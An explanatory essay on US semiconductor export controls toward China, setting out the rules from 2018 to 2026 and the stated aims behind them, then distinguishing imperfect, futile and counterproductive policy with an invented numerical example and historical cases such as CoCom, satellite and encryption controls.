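# Whether Export Controls Can Be Counterproductive: Imperfect Policy and Policy That Backfires

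## What the export controls restrict and what they are for

An export control is a government rule that forbids selling certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The United States has used such rules since the early Cold War to keep military technology from its rivals. Since 2018 it has used them to limit China's access to semiconductors, first for individual companies and then, from October 2022, for the whole country. The controls now cover the most powerful AI chips (processors built for training or running AI models), the fast memory those chips need, and the machines that make both. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

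Critics say the controls have backfired by giving Chinese firms that used to buy American chips a reason to build their own, and a home market with less foreign competition. Defenders concede that the controls leak and cost American companies money, but hold that China is still weaker than it would be without them. The two sides often cite the same facts. They disagree partly because officials have given several different reasons for the controls over the years, and a result that counts as success under one can count as failure under another.

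### How an AI chip gets made

An AI chip starts as a design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, in California, lay out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. They need software to do this, and three firms sell nearly all of it: the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States.

Nvidia has no chip factory of its own. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry begins with a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines lay a thin film over the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the film below. Each cycle makes one layer, and the foundry repeats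 it dozens of times over roughly three months. It inspects the wafer along the way because a fault in one layer can ruin the chip.

The finest layers call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and ASML of the Netherlands is their only commercial supplier. Deposition, etching and inspection tools come mostly from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, has to work without EUV, so it prints a single fine layer in several passes on an older kind of machine, which costs more and spoils more chips.

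In the last step, packaging, the foundry or a specialist firm cuts up the wafer and mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the best high-bandwidth memory.

A Chinese company that wants an Nvidia chip depends on American design, Taiwanese manufacturing, Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking equipment. Designing its own chip removes only the first dependence. A ban can work because one to three firms control almost the entire supply at several steps in production, and all of them are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security. If buyers can get an equivalent product from another country, which trade lawyers call foreign availability, a ban mostly shifts the sale to another seller.

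### The rules in order

- April 2018: The Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main business within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine.
- May 2019: The department put Huawei, China's largest telecoms and chip-design company, on the Entity List. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei.
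- 2019: The Dutch government, under American pressure, let lapse the licence that ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to SMIC. The machine never went.
- October 2022: The first countrywide rules required licences for AI chips above a performance limit and for chipmaking tools bound for advanced Chinese plants, including those making processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better. They also stopped Americans from helping such plants without a licence.
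- October 2023: Nvidia had meanwhile designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell just under the 2022 limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits to catch them.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought in high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking tools, including some made abroad.
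- April to July 2025: The Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had built to comply with the 2023 rules, and reversed itself three months later.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government got a 25% cut.
- January 2026: A new licence policy put the H200 decision into the regulations.
- November 2026: The Commerce Department restricted the renting of American computing power to Chinese companies through data centres abroad.

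The two 2026 rules pull in different directions. Before January, officials reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China with a presumption of denial, meaning they refused unless the applicant could show why they should not. They now review applications case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. A US laboratory must test the chips before they are exported. The presumption of denial still applies to a Chinese company's sites outside China, so a firm may be able to get H200s for Shanghai but not for Kuala Lumpur. Officials soon approved sales of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Reuters' *US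 Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), but Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that very few H200s had arrived.

The November rule closes a gap in the older rules, which restricted chip shipments but left Chinese firms free to rent the same chips over the internet. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance",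 which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models.

The rule took effect on November 19. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up with forbidden buyers, though American-owned companies there are exempt if they report. The rule also formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and nobody ever enforced. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the new rule is not a flat ban on renting. Some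 in Congress want to go further. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) noted that the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to write remote access into the law itself.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The controls rely largely on two legal devices. One is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American technology may be sold only under licence. It began in 1997 with organisations involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction, and named about 200 companies over its first decade. By mid-2024 it had some 715 entries for China alone. The department can license sales to listed organisations, as it did for some of Huawei's suppliers. Americans can still buy a listed company's products.

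The list's obvious weakness is that a listed company can buy through an unlisted firm. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations own at least a half share. It suspended that extension in November 2025, after negotiations with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. In the meantime, officials add names individually. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, on November 23, 2026 they listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based supplier of computing power to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities.

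The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. Ordinary controls cover goods that leave the United States, so they don't cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shenzhen. Under the rule, TSMC needs permission from the US government to ship that chip if it meets two tests. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose key equipment is itself such a product. Second, the chip must be going to a destination or recipient that the rule covers.

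Practically every advanced chip plant in the world uses some American machines, so advanced chips nearly always meet the production test. Officials therefore change the reach of the controls through the destination test. In 2020 they applied it to Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. In 2022 they applied it to advanced computing chips for China. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* covers goods headed for "any location worldwide", and Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau kept this scope in November 2026 while scrapping most of the rest. Whether goods that come under American law need a licence still depends on the country and the buyer. Under a separate provision, firms headquartered in China have needed licences wherever they operate since November 2023, a requirement that the bureau restated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement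 of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Foreign companies comply mostly because Washington could otherwise cut them off from American tools and parts.

### What the government says the controls are for

Keeping advanced chips out of military hands is the oldest and least disputed of the stated aims. When the October 2022 rules came out, the Commerce Department cited China's use of advanced chips in weapons, military planning and the surveillance of its own citizens. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave much the same reasoning in November 2026, writing that large amounts of computing power could train and run AI models that help with "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons", cyber-espionage and disinformation.

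Slowing China's AI is a broader aim, because it covers companies with no known military customers. Officials tend to present it as a means to the military aim. They reason that a capable general-purpose model can serve an army as well as a bank, so it is safer to hold back the model. The November rule openly aims to undermine any Chinese company's ability to train advanced models on American chips. Yet it exempts systems that recommend products and videos to users, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. Those systems make a lot of money, so a government that simply wanted to hurt Chinese technology companies would not have exempted them.

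The controls are also meant to preserve America's lead in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the policy that followed "freeze-in-place". The limit on what China may buy stays the same or tightens while American chips improve every year, so the gap grows. The January 2026 policy sets a much more modest goal than Sullivan's. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", but said the conditions on H200 sales were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed America's, a standard that any lead would meet.

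The last aim is to keep China dependent on American products, which requires selling to it. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the return of the H20 as a way to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. The idea is that every Nvidia chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei, which needs the revenue to develop better chips. Rhodium Group calls the policy that fits this aim a "sliding scale", under which the United States lets its companies sell better chips as Chinese chips improve, always staying slightly ahead of what Huawei can offer.

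Some controls have also served as bargaining chips. Trump administration officials said in July 2025 that they had always intended the H20 ban as one, and Lutnick suggested that they had traded it for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Shortly before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such trade. A control used as a bargaining chip succeeds when the government lifts it in exchange for something valuable enough, which makes it hard to judge by any of the other aims.

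A single sale can show how badly the aims conflict. Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to buy ten thousand H200s and Washington blocks the sale. The company buys Huawei chips instead, gets less computing power for its money, and releases its next model six months late. Blocking the sale slows China's AI, but it also makes China less dependent on American chips because Huawei gains a customer and revenue. Approving the sale would have the opposite effects. Either decision might leave the military aim unaffected, since an army probably needs far fewer chips than a consumer internet industry does and can take first pick of whatever the country has.

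The government has not chosen between these aims. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in the same sentence that it was committed to the global adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The two aims are compatible for most of the world but much harder to combine for China, because the company that would adopt the technology is often the one that officials worry about.

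The choice depends largely on timing. Rhodium Group describes one camp, which includes the AI company Anthropic, that expects AI systems to take over building their successors before long and thinks the United States has a limited window in which its advantage in computing power could be decisive. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others see such systems as another step in ordinary AI development, and warn that tighter controls would speed China's path to self-reliance. A Chinese chip industry that matures in the mid-2030s would arrive too late to make much difference if Anthropic's camp is right, but it could be the most lasting result of the controls if Huang is right.

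## What separates an imperfect policy from a counterproductive one

Suppose the United States wants a rival to get as little computing power as possible over the next five years. Without export controls, the rival would get 600 units. Officials design controls to cut this to 100, but some chips leak through and the rival gets 200. The controls still kept 400 units from the rival. They are an imperfect policy because they moved the outcome in the intended direction, but by less than planned.

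Suppose a rival would get about 600 units of a product without export controls. If it still gets about 600 with them, the policy is futile. If it gets 700, the policy is counterproductive, or has "backfired", meaning that it served its own goal worse than the alternative would have. A policy can also achieve its goal but do too much damage elsewhere. For example, controls might limit the rival to 200 units, but the harm to American companies or alliances might outweigh the benefit of keeping the other 400 from it.

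All of these verdicts depend on the 600, the counterfactual figure for what would have happened under the alternative policy. Analysts can try to count the 200 from shipments and factory output, but they have to estimate the 600 because nobody will ever observe it. Much of the argument about China is about that estimate, although the people arguing rarely put a number on it.

A harmful side effect makes a policy counterproductive only if it sets back the policy's own goal. Suppose Nvidia loses its Chinese sales and spends less on research as a result. If the goal is to limit China's computing power, the lost research is a side effect to weigh against whatever the controls achieved. If the goal is to preserve America's lead, the lost research works against that goal, and enough of it would make the policy counterproductive.

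### What to settle before judging

Scholars of economic sanctions ran into the same problem long ago. In *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, the political scientist David Baldwin (2000) complained that foreign policy analysts did not even agree on what success means. In a later op-ed, he argued that "Do sanctions work?" is a poor question and preferred to ask how successful sanctions are likely to be, for which goals, at what cost, and compared with which alternatives. Judging export controls requires specifying a goal and an alternative, and also a date and how much of the policy is being judged.

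Whether export controls have failed depends on what they were meant to do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. That is consistent with the position of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) says they exist to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress and were never going to erase it. A capable Chinese model shows that the controls did not prevent its development, but not whether they slowed it.

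In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described export controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries, and nearly any control that has a real effect will do that. In the 2025 law journal article *Chips, China and Choke Points*, Steinfeld judged that the chip controls had achieved this aim but were "in many ways actively counterproductive" to the government's broader aims. Both can be true, because China can pay a high price for a chip industry that later makes it stronger.

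A restriction backfires when it does worse than looser controls, or none, would have done. When officials relax a rule, as they did for the H200, the change backfires if it does worse than the tighter rule they gave up. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, the law professors Doni Bloomfield and Jeff Gordon (2026) call the present rules "the worst of both worlds" and propose stricter controls combined with tax credits for the American companies that lose sales. They may be right that their scheme would do better, but that would not mean the present rules backfire, because almost any policy does worse than an improved version of itself.

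The verdict on an export control can reverse depending on the date at which it is judged. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) observes that export controls have historically had limited long-run success in halting the "eventual" spread of technology. A government that wanted only a five-year delay could agree and still call its policy a success. People who disagree about how soon AI will become decisive will also disagree about which date to use.

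Finally, an evaluator has to decide whether to assess the whole policy or only its latest tightening. The October 2023 rules, which extended controls to the A800 and H800, should be compared with leaving the October 2022 rules unchanged. Comparing them with no controls would credit them with everything the 2022 rules had already achieved.

### Hirschman's warning about perverse effects

Critics accused policies of backfiring long before microchips existed. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture that the economist Albert Hirschman later expanded into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), identifies three recurring arguments in two centuries of attacks on reform, from the French Revolution to the welfare state. According to the perversity thesis, a reform worsens the problem it addresses. According to the futility thesis, it has no significant effect.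 According to the jeopardy thesis, it endangers an earlier achievement.

Hirschman's perversity and futility arguments correspond to counterproductive and futile policy, and his jeopardy argument is a special case of excessive cost. He noticed that people who object to a policy's cost have a hard time persuading anyone, because they must compare very different goods. Their case is stronger when the policy endangers an older success of a similar kind. The jeopardy argument against chip controls is that they endanger the American lead in chips, which sales to China help pay for.

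Hirschman thought that perverse effects were real but much rarer than people claimed. More often, a side effect cancels part of the benefit and "some positive margin survives". Compulsory seatbelts may cause some accidents by making some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to raise the number of fatal ones. Hirschman had studied one case himself, a 1936 Colombian land law that aimed to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it had only led landowners to evict their tenants, but he found from the historical record that it had produced a variety of useful results.

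He suspected that the argument appeals to people partly because spotting a perverse effect makes them look cleverer than the officials who missed it. The argument is also easy to make. For almost any rule, one can think of somebody with a reason to react against it, but finding out how large the reaction was takes far more work. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) looked at more recent uses of the three theses from *The Rhetoric of Reaction* and found that evidence sometimes supports them, but that they are often "evidence-free speculations".

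A familiar argument can still be correct. Hirschman later conceded that showing an objection belonged to one of his types didn't refute it, an admission that the Mises Review quotes against him. His reasons for optimism also don't fit export controls well. He expected governments to notice perverse effects and correct them, because they make policy in small, repeated steps. American officials have revised the chip rules often, but while a loophole can show up within months, a rival's new factories take years. The Chinese government is also trying to defeat the controls, whereas a driver in a seatbelt isn't trying to crash.

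### A worked example

The opening example assumed that the controls had no effect on what the rival made for itself. Critics of the chip controls think that those controls do have such an effect, and that this is their flaw. Suppose, then, that the rival responds. The numbers used here are invented.

Without controls, the rival imports 100 units of computing power a year and makes 10 units itself in year 1, with its own output growing by 5 units each year. With controls, only 20 units a year leak through, but the rival's own output doubles every year.

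| Year | Own output, no controls | All supply, no controls | Own output, controls | All supply, controls | Running total, no controls | Running total, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 30 | 110 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 115 | 20 | 40 | 225 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 120 | 40 | 60 | 345 | 130 |
| 4 | 25 | 125 | 80 | 100 | 470 | 230 |
| 5 | 30 | 130 | 160 | 180 | 600 | 410 |
| 6 | 35 | 135 | 320 | 340 | 735 | 750 |

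Over five years the rival gets 410 units with controls and 600 without, so the controls have reduced its total. In year 5 alone, however, it gets 180 with controls and 130 without, so by then they have backfired on the yearly measure. If both patterns continue, the total with controls overtakes the total without them in year 6, at 750 units to 735, and from then on the controls have backfired on both measures.

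The controls remove 80 units of imports a year, so they backfire in any year when they cause the rival to make more than 80 extra units of its own. That extra output is 0, 5, 20, 55 and 130 units in years 1 through 5, so the controls backfire in year 5.

The policy would have backfired even if enforcement had stopped every leak. The rival would still have received 160 units in year 5, compared with 130 without controls, and its running total would have passed the no-controls total in year 7 instead of year 6.

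If domestic output instead follows the no-controls path, so that the controls don't spur the rival to make anything extra, the rival gets 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 units, or 200 over five years, as in the opening example. The leak makes the policy imperfect, because without it the total would have been 100. But as long as this pattern lasts, the rival has 80 fewer units each year than it would have had without controls, so the policy never becomes counterproductive.

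The backfire comes mostly from the doubling of output each year, which nobody can count on an industry to sustain. If the rival's output under the controls grew by half each year instead, its yearly supply would not exceed the no-controls figure until year 8, and its cumulative supply would not exceed the no-controls total until year 10. A critic could therefore be right that the controls sped up the rival's industry but wrong that they have already backfired.

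The running total also counts chips from year 1 as still useful in year 5. If chips lasted only two years, the rival's working stock at the end of year 5 would be 280 units with controls and 255 without, so on this measure the controls would already have backfired.

Lifting export controls can be a mistake even if imposing them was also a mistake, because the rival's factories will remain. If officials lift the controls at the start of year 6, the rival can import 100 units on top of the 320 that it makes, and so gets 420 instead of 340. Lifting them would help only if the imports took so many sales from the rival's own firms that their output that year fell by more than 80 units. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* relays a warning that the Trump administration's chip sales to China could "backfire spectacularly" too, because American companies might be financing the Chinese AI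 that makes them obsolete. In this example, both the controls and the sales could backfire.

### Some hard cases

**Smuggled chips.** Smuggling alone is very unlikely to make controls backfire, because a country will rarely smuggle in more chips than it would have bought openly. Stockpiling might be an exception, if fear of a ban leads firms to buy more than they need. But smuggling can add enough chips to make controls backfire when the controls also spur the rival's own industry. In the table, raising smuggling from 20 to 50 units a year brings the five-year total to 560, still below 600. At 60 units a year, the total reaches 610, and the policy has backfired by that measure.

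The worst case is a ban that blocks no chips but still makes firms fear losing access to them. Even firms that can get all the foreign chips they want may switch to inferior domestic ones because they expect the next ban to work. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with some corporate funding, makes a version of this argument in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). He writes that companies cannot build billion-dollar businesses around technology that a new regulation might take away. If all 100 units in the table leaked through and domestic output doubled anyway, the controls would backfire from year 2.

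Smuggling can also be evidence that controls are working, up to a point. FDD notes that smuggled chips tend to arrive in small, irregular batches, often with large markups and no warranties, which makes it hard to build big systems. A large markup is good evidence that chips are scarce. But FDD also claims that the persistence of a black market "proves that export controls bite". If a busy black market proves that the controls bite and a quiet one proves that enforcement is good, then no amount of smuggling could count against the controls. The controls should therefore be judged by the prices and quantities of smuggled chips.

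Export controls that provoke a burst of spending that produces no chips haven't backfired, and may even have helped by getting the rival to waste its money. Steinfeld reports that in 2020, 22,000 Chinese firms registered as chip companies to qualify for subsidies, and many of them really worked in online gambling, seafood or other unrelated trades. Still, today's waste may be necessary for later success. Steinfeld says that Chinese planners think like venture capitalists, funding ten projects in the knowledge that nine might fail. Whether the spending has produced chips therefore depends partly on when it is judged.

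Export controls can slow both sides. Suppose the United States would reach a capability of 100 without controls, and its rival 80. With controls, the United States reaches 85, because its companies have less money for research, and the rival reaches 70. The controls have succeeded if the goal is to keep dangerous capabilities out of the rival's hands. But the American lead has shrunk from 20 to 15, so they have backfired if the goal is to preserve the lead. Bloomfield and Gordon fear something like this, because companies with a smaller market have less reason to invest. Showing that American companies invest less than they otherwise would isn't enough to prove that the lead has shrunk, though. If the rival had reached only 60, the lead would have grown to 25.

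**A tightening can backfire within a policy that works.** If officials in the table's example halve the leak in year 3, from 20 units a year to 10, they keep out 30 units over years 3 to 5. But the tightening alarms the rival, which builds another factory and makes 50 more units than it otherwise would have, so the five-year total rises from 410 to 430. The tightening has backfired, but the total is still below the 600 units expected without controls, so officials should undo the tightening and keep the rest of the policy.

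James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, made a similar distinction between kinds of control. In *The End of Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he wrote that bans on chipmaking tools had "set China back years", while bans on chips had only accelerated China's efforts to build its own industry. He therefore wanted to sell China chips but not the means of making them. His evidence on the chip bans is weaker than it looks, because the subsidies and espionage he mentions show China's effort, not its results. The chip bans would have backfired only if those efforts produced more computing power than the bans kept out, which may be hard for a country that can't buy the best tools.

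### Inferring too much from progress or from a gap

China's chip industry would have grown in recent years even without export controls, but critics often infer from whatever China has achieved since the controls began that they backfired. Lewis cited Huawei's use of Chinese-made 5G chips as an example of controls undercutting American leadership. Castro contrasts China five years ago, when its AI companies overwhelmingly relied on American technology, with China today, where Huawei has expanded its research and production. In the table, the rival's output under controls rises from 10 units to 160. It would have risen by 20 without controls, so the controls account for 130 units of the increase, but a before-and-after comparison would put their effect at 150. The error is small here because the example assumes a large effect. If the controls had no effect, the comparison would still put it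 at 20.

Castro has better evidence than the comparison. He points out that Huawei executives have acknowledged that American policy contributed to the company's rise, and that Chinese agencies and industry associations have sometimes opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased the rules. This evidence at least bears on what caused the change, though Huawei has an obvious interest in telling Washington that its controls are useless. Castro also concedes that the controls have delayed projects and forced Chinese firms to accept less capable technology. To show that the controls backfire, he needs to show that the later gains will outweigh those losses. He argues that they probably will, but he doesn't estimate either.

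The reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how much the missing comparison matters. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article from that month, which suggested that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed. As Steinfeld recounts, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had spent about as much as American companies to match American models that were seven to ten months old, a result he considered expected given the trend of falling costs. Amodei is not neutral, since he favours the controls, but he was right to ask whether DeepSeek did better than that trend would have predicted.

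Defenders of the controls make the opposite mistake when they infer success from China's remaining disadvantage. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* cites estimates that chips from SMIC's most advanced process cost 40 to 50 percent more to make than TSMC's equivalent, and that SMIC gets only about a third as many usable chips from the same process. It calls China's reliance on inferior hardware "direct evidence" that the controls are creating the intended friction. But some of that gap is older than the controls, and the remaining gap can still be narrower than it would have been without them. In year 5 of the table, the rival has 180 units, which is 50 more than it would have had without controls, yet it would still be far behind if the United States had 1,000.

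Shortages are more informative. Asia Society reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, had to cut new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of their previous level because its servers could not keep up. Zhipu would probably have bought more Nvidia chips if it could, which suggests that the controls were holding it back at the time. The shortage is only weak evidence about the chips Zhipu will be able to buy in 2030.

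Both FDD and Asia Society also argue that China has been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, years before the American controls. This is a stronger argument than the one about the gap, because it concerns what would have happened without the controls. In the table, it would mean that the rival's output doubled every year even without controls. The rival would then have had 810 units over five years without controls, compared with 410 with them, and the controls would never backfire. But a drive that began in 2014 could still have sped up after 2018. And a government so determined to be self-sufficient might have cut its imports of American chips even without the controls, in which case they kept out fewer chips than they seem to have.

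## Earlier export controls and whether they backfired

Older export controls are easier to judge than current ones because their results are known, although researchers can still only estimate what would have happened without them. The longest-running case is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

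### CoCom and Soviet computing

CoCom was meant to preserve the West's lead in military technology. Officials from Japan and most NATO countries met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecoms equipment and metalworking machinery. No treaty bound them, and members could ask for exceptions. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were warmer, there were thousands of exceptions each year.

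The Soviet Union still obtained a lot of embargoed technology. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) recount in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the KGB had about a thousand agents working to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about three quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Some companies also broke the rules. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers.

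The Soviet Union still lagged in computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at from three years for internal memory to more than ten for the best magnetic storage. The Soviets were much further behind in quantity. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower.

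The CIA mostly blamed the Soviet system. Managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk new technology, secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done, and officials worried that computers might help dissidents. A factory in Yerevan shows how little imported equipment could achieve by itself. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant there for making plated-wire memory, a rugged kind of computer memory useful in missiles, and stopped making that memory itself the same year. The plant could in principle produce 120 million bits a year, but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were too poor.

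Distribution was no better. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

The embargo may have been futile if the Soviets could not use the technology they obtained. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, cites a 1986 CIA assessment that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind and that export controls were only "possibly" a factor. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, add that the gap did not close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969. This is weak evidence that the embargo was futile, though, because the United States kept restricting the most sensitive technology throughout.

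There is also evidence that the embargo held Soviet computing back. Galeev and Sastry conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", and Asia Times credits CoCom with keeping out the technology that the Soviet chip industry needed. Neither separates the effect of the embargo from that of the Soviet economy. The CIA gave more useful evidence in its 1985 report, where it predicted that the Soviets could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while, if they obtained complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan. CoCom tried to stop both kinds of transfer. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was defending his own programme, but few others have offered a figure.

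The best data come from East Germany, whose spying on Western industry was largely a response to the embargo. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used a surviving database of 189,725 pieces of information that informants had sent to the Stasi, the East German security ministry. They compared the amount of information received about each industry with the productivity gap between East and West Germany from 1970 to 1989. The gap narrowed more in industries about which the Stasi had received more information. They estimate that without the spying, the gap in electronics would have been 562 percent in 1989 instead of 416 percent.

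Across the whole economy, the effect was much smaller, about 6 percentage points on a gap of 189 percent, so the gap would have been roughly 3 percent larger without spying. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) cites a later estimate by the same economists of more than 13 percent. Under both estimates, the Western technology that got through clearly helped East German industry. The technology that CoCom kept out would probably have helped too, though the study didn't measure that.

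CoCom was therefore probably an imperfect policy, and perhaps close to futile. It may also have been too costly. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the control system cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. But there is little sign that it backfired. The Soviet bloc responded mostly by stealing and copying, and by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western plant, Western technology had advanced. Glitz and Meyersson found that spying tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, which is the opposite of what critics of the chip controls fear will happen in China.

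Lind and Mastanduno are more pessimistic about today's controls, arguing that controls spread to more products over time, leak more, and cause more quarrels among allies, and that in the long run they may speed up China's technological advance. CoCom's history supports the warnings about leaks and quarrels, but not the one about acceleration. For the claim about acceleration, they rely on how China differs from the Soviet Union and on recent Chinese successes such as Huawei's 2023 smartphone and DeepSeek's R1 model, but they don't estimate what Chinese firms would have achieved without the controls.

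### Satellites

American companies began launching satellites on Chinese rockets around 1990. After a launch failure in 1996, American engineers helped investigate, and many in Congress feared that such help was also improving Chinese missiles. From 1999, a new law treated commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, so even a European manufacturer needed American permission to export a satellite containing an American component.

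European manufacturers responded by designing their products without the American components. Lewis writes in his CSIS essay that they built up their own component suppliers, sometimes with European Union subsidies, and that some smaller American suppliers left the business. Lind and Mastanduno report that the American share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Merton gives a steeper fall, from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, followed by a partial recovery to about 50 percent that he credits to commercial space policy. The two sets of figures presumably measure different things.

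Some of that loss had other causes. Merton's figures start four years before the law took effect, and demand for satellites slumped after the telecoms crash of 2000. Nobody seems to have estimated what the American share would have been without the law. Still, customers and manufacturers openly advertised satellites free of American parts, and they would have had no reason to do so without the law.

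If the goal was to preserve America's lead in space technology, the controls probably backfired. Whether they backfired as a way to deny technology to China is less clear. American engineers stopped helping Chinese rocket makers, which may have slowed them. But the controls also gave European companies a reason to stop using the American parts that gave Washington its leverage. In 2007, China launched a French-built satellite that had no American parts, so Washington had no say over it.

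Lewis similarly writes that the United States drove most of its machine toolmakers out of business by tightening controls on them after the Toshiba affair. This claim is less convincing because Japanese companies had been taking sales from American toolmakers for years before the affair.

### Encryption

In the 1990s, American software companies needed special permission to export strong encryption because the government wanted its intelligence agencies to still be able to read foreign communications. In practice, companies could usually export only products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995, a French student found one by trial and error in eight days, using ordinary computers at his institute.

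Strong encryption was easy to get outside the United States because the mathematics was public and a good programmer anywhere could turn it into software. Lewis writes that foreign companies were displacing American ones until the government removed the restrictions around the end of the decade.

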